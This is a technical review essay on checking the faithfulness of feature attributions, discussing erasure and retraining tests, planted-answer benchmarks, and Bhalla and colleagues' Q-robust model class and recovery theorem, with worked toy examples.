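# Training models whose explanations can be verified by construction

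## Feature attribution and why it is hard to check

A feature attribution explains a machine-learning model's output by marking which parts of the input mattered to it, such as pixels in a photograph, words in a review or entries on a loan application. Engineers use attributions to find out whether a model has learned what they wanted it to learn. But an attribution can be wrong, and nobody has a dependable way to tell when this happens with an ordinary trained model. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) proposes choosing the attribution method and its test first, then training models for which that method gives small explanations that pass the test.

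Most of the models concerned are classifiers. A classifier takes an input, represented as a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of labels. For example, a network that sorts photographs into cows and camels might return 0.97 for "camel" and 0.03 for "cow". The network computes these probabilities using millions of learned weights, and reading the weights does not reveal why it labelled this photograph a camel. An attribution tries to explain the output by giving each $x_i$ a score or, more simply, a one or a zero, which together form a mask over the input. An attribution computed for a model that was trained without regard to explanation is called a post-hoc explanation.

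Feature attribution methods fall into a few main families. Gradient methods take the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel, so a pixel scores high if a tiny change to it would change the output. Integrated Gradients refines this by adding up such derivatives along a path from a blank input to the real one. Erasure methods cover or remove part of the input and record how much the output changes. LIME and SHAP also alter the input, but they do so many times and summarize the results as one contribution per feature. LIME fits a linear model to the outputs for inputs near the original. SHAP estimates Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a payoff among players. A feature's Shapley value is its average effect over all combinations of the other features.

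These methods do not all measure the same thing. *Can I Trust the Explainer?* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2019) includes a toy model that scores a film review 0.7 if it contains "nice" and otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good". A review with both words scores 0.7. The model used only "nice", so an explanation that selects the features used on this input includes only that word. The Shapley calculation instead averages what each word adds to the score with and without the other word present. "Nice" adds 0.7 by itself and 0.1 when "good" is already there, for an average of 0.4. "Good" adds 0.6 by itself and nothing when "nice" is already there, for an average of 0.3. Each explanation is correct by its own definition, but a user who mistakes one for the other will draw the wrong conclusion about "good".

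### Faithful is not the same as convincing

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insisted on distinguishing it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to people. They worried about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a sensible-looking explanation that has little to do with how the model reached it. The distinction also has legal weight in American lending, where lenders must give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, read the rules as requiring that those reasons match the real basis of the model's decision.

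Human reviewers cannot check whether an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation, and everyone else can only judge whether it looks reasonable. Nor does an explanation's usefulness show that it is accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because the odd-looking highlights would lead them to reject the bad predictions, but none of the highlights would reflect the model's reasoning.

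So an evaluation has to use the model itself. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, call the difficulty a paradox because grading an explanation takes precise knowledge of the model's behaviour, which is the knowledge people lack when they ask for an explanation.

### The erasure test and the grey sky

Researchers usually get around the paradox with the erasure test, which treats an attribution as a prediction about what will happen if parts of the input are removed. Bhalla and colleagues explain it with the example of cows and camels. Suppose the classifier labels a photograph "camel", and the attribution marks the hump and the sand as important and the sky as unimportant. The tester paints over the sky, say in uniform grey, and runs the classifier again. If the attribution is right, the output should stay the same. The tester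 then restores the sky, paints over the hump and the sand instead, and expects the output to change.

Both halves have standard measures. Let $s(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to its original prediction, $x^{R}$ the input with only the marked features $R$ left in, and $x^{\setminus R}$ the input with those features taken out:

$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x^{R}), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}).$$

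A faithful mask should make the first small and the second large.

Replacing the sky in a photograph with flat grey creates an image that may be unlike anything the network saw in training. The network's output on such an out-of-distribution input may mean little. Suppose the attribution marks the sky as irrelevant, but the answer flips to "cow" when the sky is greyed out. The network may have been using the sky, which would make the attribution wrong, or it may have ignored the sky and the grey region may have changed its output. The test can't distinguish between these explanations. The other half of the test, which greys out the pixels marked as important and checks whether the output changes, has a similar problem. A mask that picks out irrelevant pixels can pass because painting over them disturbs the network enough to change the output.

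*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) reports a large effect from removing pixels. An image classifier was right 76.68% of the time on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When a random 90% of the pixels in each image were replaced with a constant, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, which shows that most of the information was still there but the first network could not use it in that form.

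Perturbation-based attribution methods also query the model on inputs far from its training data, and *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) points out that the model's outputs on such inputs are often invalid. Gradients avoid these inputs, but they measure only the response to a tiny change. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) criticizes them because this local sensitivity may not match the effect of the larger changes people care about.

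Even a perfect way of erasing features would leave some ambiguity. If the hump and the long neck are each enough for "camel", erasing either one alone changes nothing. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) notes that a removal test will then wrongly dismiss whichever feature it removes first. A mask showing only the hump would pass on sufficiency but fail on comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two measures and a third, infidelity, which checks whether the scores predict the size of the output's change, can each rank a pair of explanations in the opposite order from the others. An auditor's choice of measure can therefore affect which explanation ranks higher, though the proof doesn't show how often such reversals occur.

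### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed to deal with the strange inputs by training networks on them. Their procedure, ROAR (remove and retrain), computes an attribution for every image in the training and test sets and replaces the top-ranked 10% to 90% of pixels with the average colour. It then trains new networks from scratch on the altered images and measures their accuracy. If the top-ranked pixels are the ones that matter, accuracy should fall sharply.

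On artificial data with sixteen features, only four of them informative, a deliberately backwards ranking looked good under the ordinary erasure test because accuracy dropped early. Under ROAR, accuracy held steady until 75% of the features had been removed and the informative ones began to go, which showed that the ranking was bad. On three large image collections, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop did worse than choosing pixels at random, and no better than an edge-detection filter that doesn't use the network. Only two variants clearly beat random choice. One averages squared gradients over noisy copies of the image, and the other takes the variance of the gradients across those copies.

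The basic objection to ROAR is that it measures a retrained model, not the one in use. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged this but argued that a drop in accuracy is still good evidence that the removed pixels were informative to the original model. Steady accuracy is weaker evidence that the pixels were uninformative. Suppose the deployed network relies only on feature A, and feature B carries the same information. If A is removed, the retrained network will learn to use B and stay accurate, so ROAR will give a correct attribution a poor score. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, conclude that results obtained after retraining can't show whether an explanation is faithful to the deployed model. They add that the procedure takes a lot of computation and leaks the correct label.

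Cai and colleagues traced one such leak. For example, brown hide might count strongly towards "cow" but also appear on some camels. ROAR would remove it from cow pictures, where it ranks near the top, but leave it in camel pictures, where it has a negative score because it counts against "camel". Brown hide would then appear only on camels in the altered dataset, and a retrained network could learn that association. The team reproduced ROAR's worse-than-random results, then reversed the procedure by keeping the top-ranked features and adjusting the existing network to them. Integrated Gradients now came first on three small image sets, but it was almost indistinguishable from random on ImageNet with a Swin transformer, a newer kind of network. The benchmark therefore explains some, but not all, of the original poor results.

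An attribution map can also get a better ROAR score without containing any more information about the model. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two ways of deleting 90% of a bird photograph, neither of which used a network to choose the pixels. A retrained classifier was about 62% accurate when the deleted pixels were scattered at random, and about 5% accurate when they formed one randomly placed rectangle. Lower accuracy means a better ROAR score, so the rectangle would count as a much better explanation. Blurring a real attribution map makes the deleted regions more like solid blocks, and it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons, although blurring cannot add information about the model.

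### Planting the answer

Another way to check attributions is to build a case where the right answer is known. Zhou and colleagues took photographs of two similar bird species and assigned the labels at random, so that nothing in the original pictures could predict them. Then they altered only the images that had one of the two labels, for instance by adding a watermark or changing the hue. Any network that scores well must be using the alteration, so a good attribution should put nearly all its weight there. None of the five methods tested did so consistently. SHAP did best, putting 69% of its weight on the altered region, but that region covered 40% of the image on average. In a text version, only the choice between "a" and "the" predicted the label. Those words received 8.6% of a network's attention weight, which is often read as an attribution, slightly more than their 7.9% share of the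 text.

*How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) tested explainers on models that are sums of known parts, so each part's true contribution can be read directly from the model. SHAP again did best, and every method got worse as the models combined more features with one another. *WOMBAT* (2026), a more recent test on molecules with known answers, found more favorable results for gradient methods and SHAP sampling, which did far better than two popular perturbation-based explainers that barely beat chance. Perfect explanations remained rare.

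Passing a test with a planted answer does not show that an attribution method will work elsewhere. Madsen and colleagues point to earlier findings that faithfulness depends on both the model and the task, so a method that finds a watermark in a bird classifier may still fail on a real task such as classifying tumours, where nobody knows the right answer to check it against.

### Asking several methods

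In practice, people run several attribution methods and compare the results. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han et al., 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always compared methods and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed about the same prediction. In a follow-up study, 86% of responses to such disagreements either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or indicated that the participant did not know what to do.

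Agreement between attribution methods would not show that they are right either, since methods with similar mathematics can share a mistake. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested three methods on internal features of GPT-2 Small, an old and small language model, where they could turn features up or down and measure the effect on the output. The methods agreed with one another at rank correlations between 0.42 and 0.80, but across 116 features, none correlated above 0.28 with the measured effect. The test covered only one model, and internal features rather than raw inputs, but it is enough to show that methods can agree and still be wrong.

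### Watermarks in 2026

In a well-known success for attribution, a heat map highlighted a photographer's watermark that a classifier had been using to recognise horses. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) asked whether the map highlighted the watermark because the network used it or because watermarks are conspicuous. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions: with a watermark on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats, with one on half of each, and with none. The first group of networks learned to use the watermark. Their score for separating the two animals, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 once the watermark stopped being informative.

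The attributions barely reflected whether the watermark had been informative or pure noise in training. All five variants of the methods tested gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance whenever a watermark was present, even for networks that had never seen one in training. The watermark's presence explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in the area's relative importance, while its role in training explained at most 3%. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector. With some methods, storing the same pictures with larger numbers for darker pixels made the watermark's importance drop instead of rise.

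All five variants pass signals backwards through the network, so the study doesn't directly test LIME or erasure methods. Also, a network that never saw a watermark in training may still react to one. A map that highlights the watermark would then be faithful, but useless as a clue to what the network learned. The 3% figure is harder to explain this way, because those networks demonstrably differed in how they used the watermark, while their maps hardly differed.

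All of these checks start from a network produced by ordinary training. Bhalla and colleagues saw two ways to give the cow-and-camel test a clear meaning. The tester could fill in the sky realistically, but that takes a large generative model, which may have its own biases and is no easier to understand than the classifier. Or the tester could keep the crude grey fill and change the classifier so that painting over an irrelevant sky doesn't change its output. They chose the second way, which means accepting only models that suit the chosen fill. They call this set the Q-robust model class, where Q is the fill.

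## Fixing the test and restricting the models

Using the cow-and-camel argument requires definitions of a small explanation and of a model that suits a given fill. *Verifiable Feature Attributions* (Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, July 2023), the first version of the paper, gives both.

### The sparsest erasure mask

The explanation is a mask $m$, with a 1 for each feature kept and a 0 for each one erased. A replacement distribution $Q$ supplies the values that go in place of the erased features. It may always supply the same values, such as the dataset's average colour, or draw new ones each time, but it can't depend on the input or the label. If $q$ is one set of replacement values, the altered input is

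$$x_s(m,q) = m \odot x + (1-m) \odot q,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies feature by feature. The sparsest erasure mask is the smallest one that leaves the output nearly unchanged:

$$m(f,x,Q) = \arg\min_{m'} \|m'\|_0 \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbb{E}_{q \sim Q}\, \| f(x_s(m',q)) - f(x) \|_1 \le \epsilon .$$

Here $\|m'\|_0$ is the number of features kept. The constraint adds up how far each label's probability moves, averages this total over draws from $Q$, and requires the average to stay within a tolerance $\epsilon$. Suppose erasing the sky lowers the probability of "camel" from 0.97 to 0.92 and raises that of "cow" from 0.03 to 0.08. The total movement is 0.10, which a tolerance of 0.1 just allows. The largest possible total is 2, which occurs when a model switches from certainty in one label to certainty in another.

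The formula covers only the sufficiency half of the erasure test, so a mask can still show the hump and leave out an equally informative neck.

Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, had already defined nearly the same quantity. They looked for the smallest set of features that keeps a classifier's score almost constant when random values replace all the others, measuring the change by its average square. They took the network as given and asked how hard such a set is to find. For yes-or-no features, they reported that the problem is complete for the complexity class $\mathsf{NP}^{\mathsf{PP}}$, which is assumed to be significantly harder than NP. The smallest set is also hard to approximate. Keeping all $d$ features always satisfies the constraint and gives a set at most $d$ times too large. Unless P equals NP,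 no fast algorithm can guarantee a factor of $d^{1-\alpha}$ for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, even one so small that the factor is close to $d$.

Macdonald and colleagues saw a choice between heuristics and stronger restrictions on the problem, and chose heuristics. Bhalla and colleagues restrict the problem, but their restriction deals with the choice of $Q$ and doesn't make the smallest mask easy to find, so they also have to approximate it.

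### Turning the search around

An unsuitable $Q$ makes masks larger. If even a small grey patch disrupts the network's prediction, the mask has to keep nearly all of the sky. The obvious response is to look for replacement values that suit the given network.

*Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) splits a network's output into contributions from groups of features that have an effect only when all are present, such as a bird's forehead, eyes and beak. It treats the replacement values that give the simplest breakdown as the best. One example is the function $w(x_p - 2)(x_q - 3)$ at $x_p = 3$, $x_q = 4$, where its value is $w$. Replacing $x_p$ with 2 or $x_q$ with 3 makes the product zero, so the only contribution comes from the pair, and the Shapley values are $0.5w$ each. If 1 replaces both features, the same function splits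 into four contributions, of $2w$, $-4w$, $-3w$ and $6w$. The Shapley value of $x_p$ becomes $-w$, and that of $x_q$ falls from half the output to 0.

Ren and colleagues also scored each fill on how much of the original effects it left behind and how many new effects it created, with lower scores being better. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, filling with average values scored 0.30 and filling with zeros scored 1.17. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, average values scored 0.80 and zeros did better at 0.66. Their learned values scored 0.22 on MNIST and 0.12 on CIFAR-10. A fill that works well for one trained network can therefore be a poor choice for another. It is possible to find a better one, but Ren and colleagues acknowledge that this takes a lot of computation.

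Bhalla and colleagues considered the search over all possible distributions too complex and turned the problem around. They fix $Q$ first and admit only models for which no other replacement distribution gives smaller masks on average:

$$\mathcal{F}_v(Q) = \Big\{ f : Q \in \arg\min_{Q'} \mathbb{E}_{x} \| m(f,x,Q') \|_0 \Big\}.$$

They called this set the $Q$-verifiable model class. Their formula has an equals sign before the $\arg\min$. This report uses a membership sign instead to allow for ties, which are common.

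"Sparsest" compares different fills for the same model, so a model can belong to the class without its explanations being short enough to read. With photographs of 50,000 pixels, a model whose masks keep 45,000 pixels under $Q$ belongs if every other fill would need at least as many, while a model whose masks keep only 500 is excluded if some other fill would need 499. Bhalla and colleagues accept that their attributions, and all others, are inapplicable when the entire input carries information about the label.

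A workshop abstract for *Verifiable Feature Attributions* states that attributions for standard models cannot be verified and offers "verifiability tuning" as the remedy. When the work appeared at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, months later in 2023, Bhalla and colleagues had replaced "verifiable" with "discriminative" in the title. They had also renamed the model class $Q$-robust and the procedure distractor erasure tuning.

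"Robust" is the better word because membership depends on how a model responds to erasure, and the definition provides no way to check it. To confirm that a network belongs, someone would have to compare $Q$ with every other distribution, which is the search that the reversal was meant to avoid. An engineer can measure whether the masks under $Q$ are small and whether they pass the erasure test. These measurements can be useful, but they don't establish membership.

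### Two models that agree on all the data

A toy case shows what the restriction is for. Each input has three features. The first, $x_1$, is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and its sign is the label. The second, $x_2$, is noise, and the third, $x_3$, is always 1 in the data. $Q$ replaces every erased feature with 0, and the tolerance is 0.1.

Model A reads the sign of $x_1$ and is certain of its answer, except that it gives each label a probability of one half when $x_1$ is 0. Model B behaves in the same way when $x_3$ is 1, but reverses its answer when $x_3$ is 0. Both are right on every input that can occur, so no test on held-out data will distinguish them. For an input with $x_1 = 1$, the masks have these effects:

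| Features kept | $x_1$ and $x_3$ after erasure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0 | Half and half | Half and half |
| $x_1$ | 1, 0 | Correct | Reversed |
| $x_3$ | 0, 1 | Half and half | Half and half |
| $x_1$ and $x_3$ | 1, 1 | Correct | Correct |

Keeping or erasing $x_2$ doesn't change either model's answer. A half-and-half answer is a distance of 1 from a certain one, and a reversed answer is a distance of 2, so both exceed the tolerance. The sparsest mask therefore keeps only $x_1$ for model A, and both $x_1$ and $x_3$ for model B. The case $x_1 = -1$ works the same way, so the sparsest masks keep an average of one feature for A and two for B.

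A different fill still replaces $x_1$ and $x_2$ with 0 but replaces $x_3$ with 1. Model B then never receives the value that makes it reverse, so $x_1$ alone is enough. Because this fill gives B smaller masks than $Q$ does, B is outside the class for $Q$.

B does respond to $x_3$, so its two-feature mask isn't exactly false. But $x_3$ never varies in the data, so it can't help predict the label, and marking it would mislead an engineer who wants to know what the model learned from the data. With model A, the same crude fill picks out the one informative feature. Bhalla and colleagues' recovery theorem generalises this result to ideal predictors in the class, under conditions on the data.

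### Cases the definition gets wrong

A classifier that returns the same probabilities for every input belongs to the class for every $Q$. Its output doesn't change when everything is erased, so its masks are empty, and no fill can improve on zero features. The empty masks are correct because the model uses none of the input, but the model is useless. The class therefore needs a separate accuracy requirement. The recovery theorem supplies one by considering only the best possible predictor, and the tuning procedure does so by penalizing departures from the original model.

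The next case is more awkward because the definition, read literally, excludes model A. Let another fill, $Q'$, always supply $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$ and $x_3 = 1$, which is a typical positive example. If all three features of a positive input are erased, $Q'$ replaces them with values that model A also classifies as positive, so the sparsest mask is empty. For a negative input, the mask must still keep $x_1$. With equal numbers of positive and negative inputs, the sparsest masks keep 0.5 features on average, compared with 1 under the zero fill. The zero fill is therefore no longer the best, and model A drops out of its class.

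Requiring $Q'$ to be independent of the input and the label doesn't prevent this, because a constant is independent of everything. The gain can also exceed one half. If nine inputs in ten were positive, the average would fall to 0.1. But the trick can't empty the masks for both labels. If model A gives the positive label an average probability $p$ after total erasure, the distances from the two certain answers are $2(1-p)$ and $2p$. These add up to 2, so they can't both be below a tolerance of less than 1.

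The same could happen with photographs. If the fill always came from one typical camel picture, a camel photograph could have an almost empty mask because the fill would supply the hump.

The natural fix is to allow only replacements that carry no information about the label. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (Izzo, Lipani and colleagues, 2020) proposes something close to this for Shapley values. It chooses replacement values that put the model's output at the decision threshold, a probability of 0.5 in its experiments. On artificial data and records of credit-card defaults, this was the only one of five choices that steadily reduced the model's confidence to zero as more features were removed. The computation needed to find such values grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers.

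This condition restores model A to its class. When $x_1$ is missing, a neutral fill leaves A with a 50/50 prediction, so every mask must include $x_1$. The smallest possible mask therefore has one feature, and the zero fill achieves that size. Model B remains excluded because the fill that disqualified it, with 0 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_3$, is also neutral.

In general, however, it isn't enough for a fill to be neutral when everything is erased. Suppose the data have two features, each $+1$ or $-1$ at random, and the label is the sign of their product. A model multiplies them and answers half and half if either is 0. If erased features are filled with 0, the model needs both. Now suppose the first feature is filled with 0 and the second with $+1$. With everything erased, the model still answers half and half, so this fill counts as neutral. But whenever the second feature was already $+1$,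 keeping the first is enough. The average number of features needed drops from 2 to 1.5, so the zero fill again scores worse. To prevent this, the condition has to be that, for every set of kept features, the filled-in values don't make the model more confident about the label than the kept features justify.

A neutral value can also be hard to define. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) uses an example with height, weight and gender, and notes that an uninformative baseline may not exist. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about tabular data, where choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change an attribution. The repair makes the definition coherent, but someone applying it to loan records still has to decide which value represents an erased income.

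### Evaluating explanations, restricting form, restricting behaviour

There are three broad strategies for getting explanations that people can rely on: training models to suit a fill, evaluating explanations of an existing model, and using only models with a simple form. Each leaves different questions unresolved.

| Strategy | Fixed | Varied | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate explanations of an existing model | The trained model | The attribution method and the fill | Nothing in the model, though some methods fit a mask or replacement values |
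| Restrict the architecture | The form of the model, from which people read the explanation | The model within that form | Coefficients or branching rules |
| Restrict behaviour by training | The mask formula, $Q$ and the test | The weights of an ordinary network | Weights that suit $Q$, and a mask for each input |

There is a theoretical reason for some kind of restriction. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies attribution methods with two properties. First, the scores must add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline. Second, when a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's score must depend only on that feature's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

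Suppose a rejected applicant wants to know whether a higher credit score would raise the model's estimate. If the model could be any reasonably complex neural network, the applicant can't be sure of doing better than a random guess from these attributions alone. Two networks can have the same attribution but respond in opposite ways near the applicant's data, because the attribution scores also depend on how each network behaves far away, at the baseline. Linear models don't have this problem, and Bilodeau and colleagues point out that a result like this requires some assumption about how rich the model class is.

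The theorem doesn't cover sparsest erasure masks, whose ones and zeros don't add up to a change in output. So it isn't evidence for Bhalla and colleagues' particular class, but it does show why expecting one attribution method to work for every network is risky.

Restricting the architecture is the oldest approach. Rudin (2018) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that a separate explanation can never match a complicated model perfectly, because if it did, it could replace the model. One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again, based on more than 130 factors. A three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes predicts this about as well, and a judge can read all of it.

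Rudin also criticised journalists at ProPublica, who fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in that model, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Race could have mattered in their model even if COMPAS used only age and criminal history, because both are correlated with race. A readable model prevents this mistake because its explanation is the calculation itself.

A simple model form also makes some explanations easier to compute. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) studies the problem of finding the smallest sufficient subset, meaning the smallest set of features whose values fix the prediction whatever values the other features take. This requirement is stricter than the one for a sparsest erasure mask, which only has to work on average over $Q$. For yes-or-no features and a linear classifier,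 an algorithm can find the smallest sufficient subset quickly. The problem is NP-complete for a class of branching diagrams that includes decision trees, and harder still for neural networks.

The order changes somewhat when the task is only to check a proposed subset. Checking is fast for both the linear classifier and the diagrams, but not for neural networks under standard assumptions. A decision tree's explanations can therefore be easy to check even when its shortest one is hard to find. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that computational difficulty is the right measure of interpretability. A linear model with thousands of terms, for example, is easy for a computer to handle but too large for a person.

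Critics usually object that this approach reduces accuracy, which Rudin disputes, particularly for tabular data with meaningful features. Another objection is that many networks described as interpretable are only partly interpretable. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of older language models with attention. The attention weights form a readable weighted sum, but they apply to the output of another network, which has already mixed information from different words. A high weight at the position of "excellent" therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model relied on that word.

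Developers can restrict a model's behaviour without changing its architecture. Madsen and colleagues place Bhalla and colleagues' method in a group where developers optimise a model until an existing explanation method becomes faithful for it. The network can keep the same layers and number of weights, but the training changes how it responds when features are removed.

This approach assumes that a measure simple enough to optimise is close enough to faithfulness, and that what the model learns about erasure carries over to unfamiliar inputs. Madsen and colleagues warn that similar confidence in both older approaches proved misplaced. One known failure is encoding, where the choice of which features to show gives away the label.

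*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* goes further and makes training part of the definition of faithfulness. One of its two conditions is that the model must have been trained on, or regularised for, the kinds of altered input that the attribution uses. The $Q$-robust class has no such condition, so Model A belongs to it (after the repair) even if it never saw a zero in training and answers half and half by luck. The training condition is easier to check, since developers know what they trained on, but it doesn't ensure that the model learned to handle the alterations well.

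### What post-hoc evaluation does better

Testing explanations of an existing model has an advantage over both restrictions because it examines the model actually in use. The objection to ROAR applies to any mask computed for a retrained network. Even if the old and new networks agree on almost every output, their masks may differ, as they do for models A and B, which agree on every real input.

The method in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (2021) also requires less than that of Bhalla and colleagues, which needs the original model and the whole training set. It looks for the smallest set of features that preserves the output, and it works with any differentiable network after training. Madsen and colleagues observe that firms assessing loans and insurance risks usually lack the staff to build custom interpretable models and start with an off-the-shelf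 model. For these firms, a method that needs no new training may be the only option.

Post-hoc tests can be reliable when the question is narrow enough. Bilodeau and colleagues found that once a user specifies what they want to know, running the model many times can do better than a complicated attribution method. For instance, to find out whether a network uses the watermark on an X-ray, a tester can vary the watermark and record the output. The tester doesn't have to interpret an attribution, but does have to suspect the watermark first.

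Comparisons between attribution methods may also hold even when the fill is poorly chosen. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested explanations of small language models that make quick decisions, using two ways of removing words. On one task, which asks how two sentences are logically related, switching to a mask symbol lowered comprehensiveness for one method from 0.664 to 0.598 and for KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, from 0.658 to 0.584. Both scores got worse, but methods that remove words in groups still did better than removing one word at a time and better than random rankings. The scores were less dependable than the comparisons, because they partly reflected how the model reacted to the mask symbol.

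## What the recovery theorem proves

In their recovery theorem, Bhalla and colleagues prove that, for the best possible predictor for $Q$ in their model class, the sparsest erasure mask marks exactly the part of the input that carries information about the label. A mask for a camel photograph would show the camel and leave out the sky. This would provide a correct answer to compare attributions with, which is usually missing.

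### Signal and distractor

In the theorem, the signal is the informative part of the input and the distractor is the rest. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) used the same terms for an input that is a sum, $x = s + d$, where the signal $s$ contributes to the output and the distractor $d$ does not. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) replaced the sum with a mask, so that each pixel belongs entirely to one part or the other. The signal is then the smallest set of pixels whose removal leaves the rest independent of the label.

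That rule can pick out a useless signal. In the earlier example where the label is the sign of the product of two random features, either feature alone is independent of the label, so the rule keeps one feature and discards the other, although the one it keeps predicts nothing. The NeurIPS version of Bhalla and colleagues' paper prevents this with a further condition. Its signal mask $m(x)$ must satisfy three:

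1. $p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x \odot m(x))$, so the kept features predict the label as well as the whole input does.
2. $p(y \mid x \odot (1-m(x))) = p(y)$, so the remaining features, taken together, do not help to predict it.
3. No smaller mask satisfies both of these conditions.

The first condition must concern the values of the kept features, not information that the choice of mask might reveal. A suitable mask always exists because keeping every feature satisfies the first two conditions. Sometimes no smaller mask works. Srinivas and colleagues give the example of a dataset that mixes ordinary photographs with images of deep space, where even the background is a clue to the class.

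The workshop version instead describes how the data arise:

$$x = s \odot m + d \odot (1-m).$$

In the workshop version, the signal $s$ depends on the label, while the mask $m$ and the distractor $d$ do not. Any mask that leaves out part of $m$ must predict the label less well. These conditions fit fewer datasets than the NeurIPS ones, because they don't let an object's outline depend on what the object is. Cows and camels have different outlines, and so do the handwritten digits in Bhalla and colleagues' own experiments, where they define the signal as the pixels inside the digit. The NeurIPS conditions allow such outlines, but they lose two properties of the workshop version that help the proof, namely that the distractor extends behind the object and is independent of it.

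In both versions, "carries information about the label" applies to the kept features jointly. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with $X_1 = Y - X_2$, where $X_2$ is independent of the label $Y$. Adding the two features recovers $Y$ exactly, so the best predictor needs $X_2$ even though $X_2$ predicts nothing by itself. The paper calls such a feature a suppressor. Age can be a suppressor if a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, because a model needs a patient's age to determine whether their blood pressure is unusual. Lighting can also be a suppressor in photographs.

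The three conditions put both $X_1$ and $X_2$ in the signal. The older sum could split the input more finely, as $(Y, 0) + (-X_2, X_2)$, but a mask can't split $X_1$ into a useful part and a nuisance. Haufe and colleagues argue that, for most purposes, an attribution should mark a feature only if it is associated with the label. A mask that recovered the signal perfectly would fail this standard, although it would correctly show which inputs the model needs.

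### The proof in four steps

The proof covers the case where the tolerance $\epsilon$ is zero and the predictor is Bayes-optimal, meaning it gives the exact probabilities $p(y \mid x)$ for every input that can occur.

1. Keep the signal and fill in the rest with distractors from other examples. The result is another input that could have come from the data. This step needs distractors that are interchangeable between examples.
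2. On such inputs the predictor's output is known, and it depends only on the signal. With this ideal fill, the sparsest erasure mask is therefore the signal. This step needs a non-redundant signal, and every mask that omits part of it has to fail the test.
3. Now return to the chosen fill $Q$, such as flat grey. The predictor belongs to the class for $Q$, so its masks under $Q$ are on average no larger than under any other fill, including the ideal one. This step needs an optimal predictor that belongs to the class.
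4. The masks under $Q$ are therefore the signal. This step needs a guarantee that no mask smaller than the signal can pass under $Q$.

Distractors can be independent of the label without being interchangeable. Suppose half the photographs were taken at night. The animal's pixels reveal both the species and the time of day, while the sky reveals only the time of day. All three NeurIPS conditions then hold with the animal as the signal and the sky as the distractor. But swapping skies can put a sunlit camel under a night sky, which never occurs in the data, so the optimal predictor's output there could be anything. The workshop version rules this out by drawing $s$ and $d$ separately.

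### When two regions each suffice

If the hump and the neck each identify a camel with certainty, both belong to the signal, because the remainder would still contain label information if either were left out. But the sparsest erasure mask keeps only the smaller of the two. Bhalla and colleagues exclude this case by assuming a non-redundant signal, meaning that the smallest mask that satisfies the first condition also satisfies the second. The workshop version builds the same assumption into its description of the data.

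Photographs often seem to violate it. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) searched 3,923 ImageNet photographs for separate regions that would each keep a standard network's label, with at least 90% of its original confidence, when a plain colour covered the rest of the image. It found two or more non-overlapping regions in 1,871 photographs (48%). The paper also tested an earlier search method from *One Explanation is Not Enough* (Shitole, Li and colleagues, 2020), which divides each image into a 7-by-7 grid. That method found several regions in 1,166 of the photographs, though a few of its regions supported a label other than the network's first choice.

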